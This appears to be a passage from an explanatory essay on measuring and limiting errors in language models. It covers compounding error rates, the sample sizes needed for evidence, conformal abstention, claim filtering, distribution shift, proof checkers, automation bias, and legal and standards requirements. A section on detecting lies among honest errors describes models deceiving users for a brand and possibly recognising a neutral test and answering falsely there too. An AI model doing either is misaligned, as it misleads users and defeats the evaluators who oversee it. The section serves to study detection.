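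Whether a pharmacist should review every answer depends on costs, so the theorems can't settle it. If a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong dose costs $100,000 on average, reviewing every answer is worthwhile when more than one answer in 16,000 is wrong. The pharmacy therefore needs to know its error rate fairly precisely, even if it keeps the pharmacist.

### Errors over many steps

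A model that carries out a long task has many chances to make an error. If each step has an error rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

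An error rate of 2% may be acceptable for single questions, but at that rate per step, 64% of 50-step tasks would contain an error. To keep that share below 5%, the rate per step has to be about 0.1%.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a document at the start may repeat the mistake at every later step, which concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. If 2% of steps contain an error, a 50-step task has one error on average, however the errors are distributed. The share of tasks with an error could be as low as 2%, if every step in those tasks were wrong, or as high as 100%, if every task had exactly one error.

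Checking each step before the next one begins makes errors in long tasks much less common. If a model makes an error in 2% of steps and a checker corrects 90% of those errors, the rate per step falls to 0.2%, and the share of 50-step tasks with an error falls from 64% to about 10%. A check at the end may find the same errors, but by then the model may have built on them or taken an irreversible action.

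### Evidence for a low error rate

Showing that errors are rare takes a lot of testing. If the true error rate is p, a test of n independent questions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p questions answered without error, enough to bring this chance below 5%. Each error found increases the number of questions required.

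| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

An expert who takes ten minutes to check an answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to check 30,000. The model's error rate must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of giving 30,000 answers without an error. A model that errs once in 100,000 answers has a 74% chance, while one that errs once in 20,000 meets the target but has only a 22% chance.

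An automated grader is cheaper, but the errors it misses weaken the evidence. If it misses half of them, the tester needs 60,000 answers with no detected errors instead of 30,000. People also have to check a sample of the answers to measure the grader's miss rate.

The trials must be independent and resemble actual use. Asking 100 versions of each of 300 questions gives 30,000 answers but far less information than asking 30,000 separate questions, because a model that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. An updated model may behave differently, in which case the earlier results no longer apply.

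### Choosing when to decline

Developers who can't make a model accurate enough can have it decline more questions. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use questions with known answers to decide how cautious a system should be. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it as follows:

1. The model answers each question several times, say ten. The system picks the answer that agrees with the most others, and the number of others that agree with it is its score.
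2. The developers do this for n questions that they have set aside and whose answers they know.
3. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers that the system would give if it declined every question with a score below the threshold.
4. They choose the lowest threshold that satisfies (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest error rate they will accept.

Suppose α is 2% and the developers have 999 questions, so they can allow at most 19 wrong answers. If a threshold of 5 leaves 31 wrong answers, a threshold of 6 leaves 22, and a threshold of 7 leaves 15, they choose 7. The system then has at most a 2% chance of answering the next question wrongly.

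The guarantee requires the new question to come from the same source as the 999, so that each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one. If the developers also knew the answer to the new question, they could choose a threshold with at most 20 wrong answers among all 1,000, and the chance that the new question is among those 20 would be at most 2%. They don't know the answer, but the extra 1 in the formula counts the new question as one the system got wrong, which makes their actual threshold at least as strict.

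The error rate stays below 2% even if the score is poor, though the system then declines more questions. But if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times on 3% of questions, no threshold can meet a 2% target unless the system declines everything.

The 2% is also an average over all the sets of 999 questions the developers might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. For more certainty, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose dividing the questions into groups, finding a slightly stricter threshold for each group and using the strictest. With three groups, the error rate is below about 2.7 times the target with 95% probability.

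### The share of given answers that are wrong

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the example, if the system answers 640 of the 999 questions and gets 15 wrong, its selective error, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 2.3%. Selective error matters more to a user who acts on the answers, but it is harder to control.

A looser threshold cannot reduce the number of wrong answers, but it can raise or lower selective error because it also adds right answers. A few lucky right answers among the held-out questions can therefore make a loose threshold look safe. One earlier method chose the loosest threshold that passed a test on the held-out questions. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which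 that method exceeds its target for this reason.

Their own method starts from a strict threshold that has already passed a test on separate data, and loosens it only slightly. The initial safety margin determines how much it can loosen the threshold. Suppose the target for selective error is 10%, and at the strict threshold the system answers half of all questions and gets 4% of those answers wrong. With 1,000 held-out questions, their formula lets the system answer at most 33 more of them, which raises coverage by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee again holds only on average over possible sets of held-out questions.

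*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simpler rule. The rule calculates an upper confidence bound on selective error at each threshold, then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target. Comparing many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one bound is too low by chance, so the bounds should be wide enough to hold for all thresholds at once.

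### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer may contain one false claim among twenty true ones, and withholding the whole answer would lose the true ones too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims instead. A program splits the answer into claims and scores each one, for example by how often it appears in five other answers to the same question. For each held-out question, people label the claims as true or false, and the developers find the lowest score threshold such that every claim kept at that threshold, or at any higher one, is true. They then sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.

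With 99 held-out questions and a target of 90%, the developers use the 90th threshold on the list. The next question is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions relative to the others, so there is a 90% chance that this threshold is strict enough for it. On average, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims, as long as the new questions come from the same source.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested a claim filter with GPT-4. On short biographies, the filter raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 30% to 80% and kept about half the claims. In a paragraph about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it removed his birthday and a claim about award nominations but kept his profession and his newspaper, which fits the theory of arbitrary facts.

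The guarantee doesn't cover how much of the answer remains after filtering, and an empty answer counts as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that received a suitable reference text with each question. At high targets, the filter often left answers that were empty or of little use. The paper also found that small programs that check whether a text supports a claim worked at least as well as language models that rate the claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

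### When conditions change

All these guarantees fail if the questions in use differ from the held-out ones. Suppose 90% of the held-out questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 11%. The average error rate is 2%. If half of the questions people ask are hard, the average rises to 6% with the same model and threshold.

Even when the average error rate stays within the guaranteed limit, people who ask hard questions get far more wrong answers than that limit suggests. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. They propose a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as hard questions on one subject, with a stricter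 statistical test so that all the thresholds hold at once.

On a set of school science questions, two of their three models then stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Salem and colleagues point out that 500 trials without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of about 0.6%. On a harder test, the models either declined everything or slightly exceeded the budget in one group.

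Guarantees for many groups require much more data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each of 100 groups, a tester who divides the 5% risk equally among them needs about 76,000 error-free trials per group, or 7.6 million in total.

A change in how the model runs can break a guarantee even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used eight small models to test a method that returns a set of options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible words, and the quantization, which stores its parameters in fewer bits. Companies often change both to save money or speed up a service. In one test, the sets included the right answer 90% of the time when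 the settings matched those used to choose the threshold for including an option. With other settings, they included it 64% of the time on average and 51% at worst.

The size of the effect varied widely between models and tests, so a company can't correct for it with a fixed allowance. The company can find a threshold for each combination of settings it might use and apply the most conservative one. This restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the sets larger and therefore less informative.

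False material can also weaken the filter for long answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers fell below the target. Adding false claims to the held-out answers restored the guarantee only when enough were added. The filter then left many more answers empty.

### People who look for errors

A low average error rate offers little protection against someone who wants the model to fail. Suppose a customer-service model gives a wrong answer to one question in 10,000. Someone who uses a script to try 10,000 different questions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model gets wrong, and can then ask it again or share it with others. If they keep repeating it, the error rate on their questions may be close to 100%. Testing on held-out questions doesn't measure this risk, because those questions represent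 ordinary users.

Repeated testing by people who try to make the system fail can find some of these questions before release. Limiting what an error can do as well is usually safer. For instance, if staff must approve refunds above a certain amount, a customer who tricks the model into promising one gains nothing. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard, which works even if nobody knows which questions cause errors.

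### Exact checkers

Some answers can go through a check that doesn't make the kinds of mistakes a language model makes. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs in which people or models write mathematical proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step does not.

Checking proofs with a proof assistant's kernel makes the model's error rate much less important. If only one attempt in 100 produces a valid proof, the model needs about 100 attempts on average, and the kernel rejects the invalid ones. The errors waste time and money, but nobody has to rely on them. They also don't accumulate, so an accepted proof with 10,000 steps is as trustworthy as one with ten.

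Lean's kernel checks that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative, and dividing by zero gives 0 by convention. Someone who forgets this can write a valid proof of a different claim. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half the problems in a widely used test of theorem proving.

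The same problem arises when people prove that software is correct. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that its output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

People therefore still have to check the statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state may need thousands of lines to prove. The remaining risks are that a person misreads those few lines or that the kernel has a fault. To guard against a faulty kernel, some projects check important proofs with a second, independently written one.

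Most everyday claims have no exact checker, but parts of them may. A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in its source, that a case is listed in a legal database, or that a dose is below the maximum for a medicine. It can't confirm that the quotation is in context, that the case supports the argument, or that the patient needs the medicine.

### Human review

People can check what programs can't, but they tend to trust a system that is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only 45%.

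Rare errors are also harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did. If reviewers of text behave similarly, cutting a model's error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, would cut the rate of undetected errors only about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3%.

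When reviewers don't check a model's output, its false statements can end up in court filings. In the 2023 case that led to the $5,000 fine, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. In a 2025 case in California, *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms filed a ten-page brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. Several lawyers had handled the brief without checking the citations. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or almost had, until he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

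A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving invented material by the end of 2025. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes, so these cases are evidence that a reviewer may skip even an easy check when the text looks professional. The database can't show how often lawyers miss such errors, because it includes only those that someone noticed, and many of the filings came from people without a lawyer.

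Companies can measure how reliable their reviewers are, and make them more reliable, by planting known errors among a model's answers. Airport security systems do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A company could also ask reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that measures like this reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, although people liked them less. They also take more of the reviewer's time, which reduces the savings from using a model.

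### Lies among honest errors

Honest errors make lies harder to find. Suppose 2% of a model's statements are honest errors and 0.01% are lies. In 10,000 statements, that is 200 honest errors and one lie. A perfect detector of falsehoods flags all 201, and reviewers may come to assume that every alarm is an honest mistake. The detector also misses statements that are true but misleading.

Detecting a lie requires knowing what the model would have answered without a motive to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, asks a question in a neutral setting and again in one that gives the model such a motive. An honestly mistaken model should give the same wrong answer both times, so a different answer in the second setting suggests a lie. The larger models tested were more accurate but not more honest, so a falling error rate is not evidence that a model lies less.

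This comparison can also mistake a guess for a lie, because a model that is guessing may give different answers by chance. The tester therefore has to repeat the neutral question and set aside cases where the answers vary. Suppose that, with this precaution, the test recognises 90% of lies and mistakes 5% of honest errors for lies. In 10,000 statements it still raises about ten false alarms for each lie, even if it never flags a true statement. The comparison could also miss a lie if the model recognised the neutral setting as a test and gave the same false answer there.

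Lies may be easier to detect in bulk if they all serve the same purpose. Suppose a shopping assistant sometimes lies in favour of one brand, while its honest errors are equally likely to help or harm that brand. With the rates above, about 8 million statements would contain 160,000 honest errors and 800 lies. The number of false statements favouring the brand would exceed half of all false statements by 400, or twice the typical random variation. This would be moderate evidence of a bias, but it wouldn't show which statements were lies.

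Reducing honest errors helps more directly. If the rate of honest errors fell from 2% to 0.02%, a perfect falsehood detector would flag two honest errors for every lie instead of 200. Training a model to decline to answer when it is unsure therefore makes deception easier to detect, as well as sparing users from mistakes.

### What laws and standards require

Laws on accuracy mostly require reasonable care or honest disclosure and don't set a maximum error rate. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Most of these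 duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses like these.

European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are not. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. One remedy in such a case would be for the model to decline to give a date.

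Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case that Xu and colleagues mention, the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which was against the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another.

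Professionals remain responsible for work they hand to a model. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers should verify a model's output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

Claims about accuracy need evidence. Pieces Technologies, a company that sold summaries of patient records to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in a 2024 settlement to explain how it defined and calculated such figures. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 error-free trials.

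The US standards agency NIST lists confidently stated falsehoods, which it calls confabulation, as a risk in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a permitted rate. Standards for industrial safety equipment are closer to the engineered tolerance that Suzuki and colleagues have in mind. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions used only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, into four levels by how often they may fail when needed. The lowest level allows up to one failure in ten, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000.
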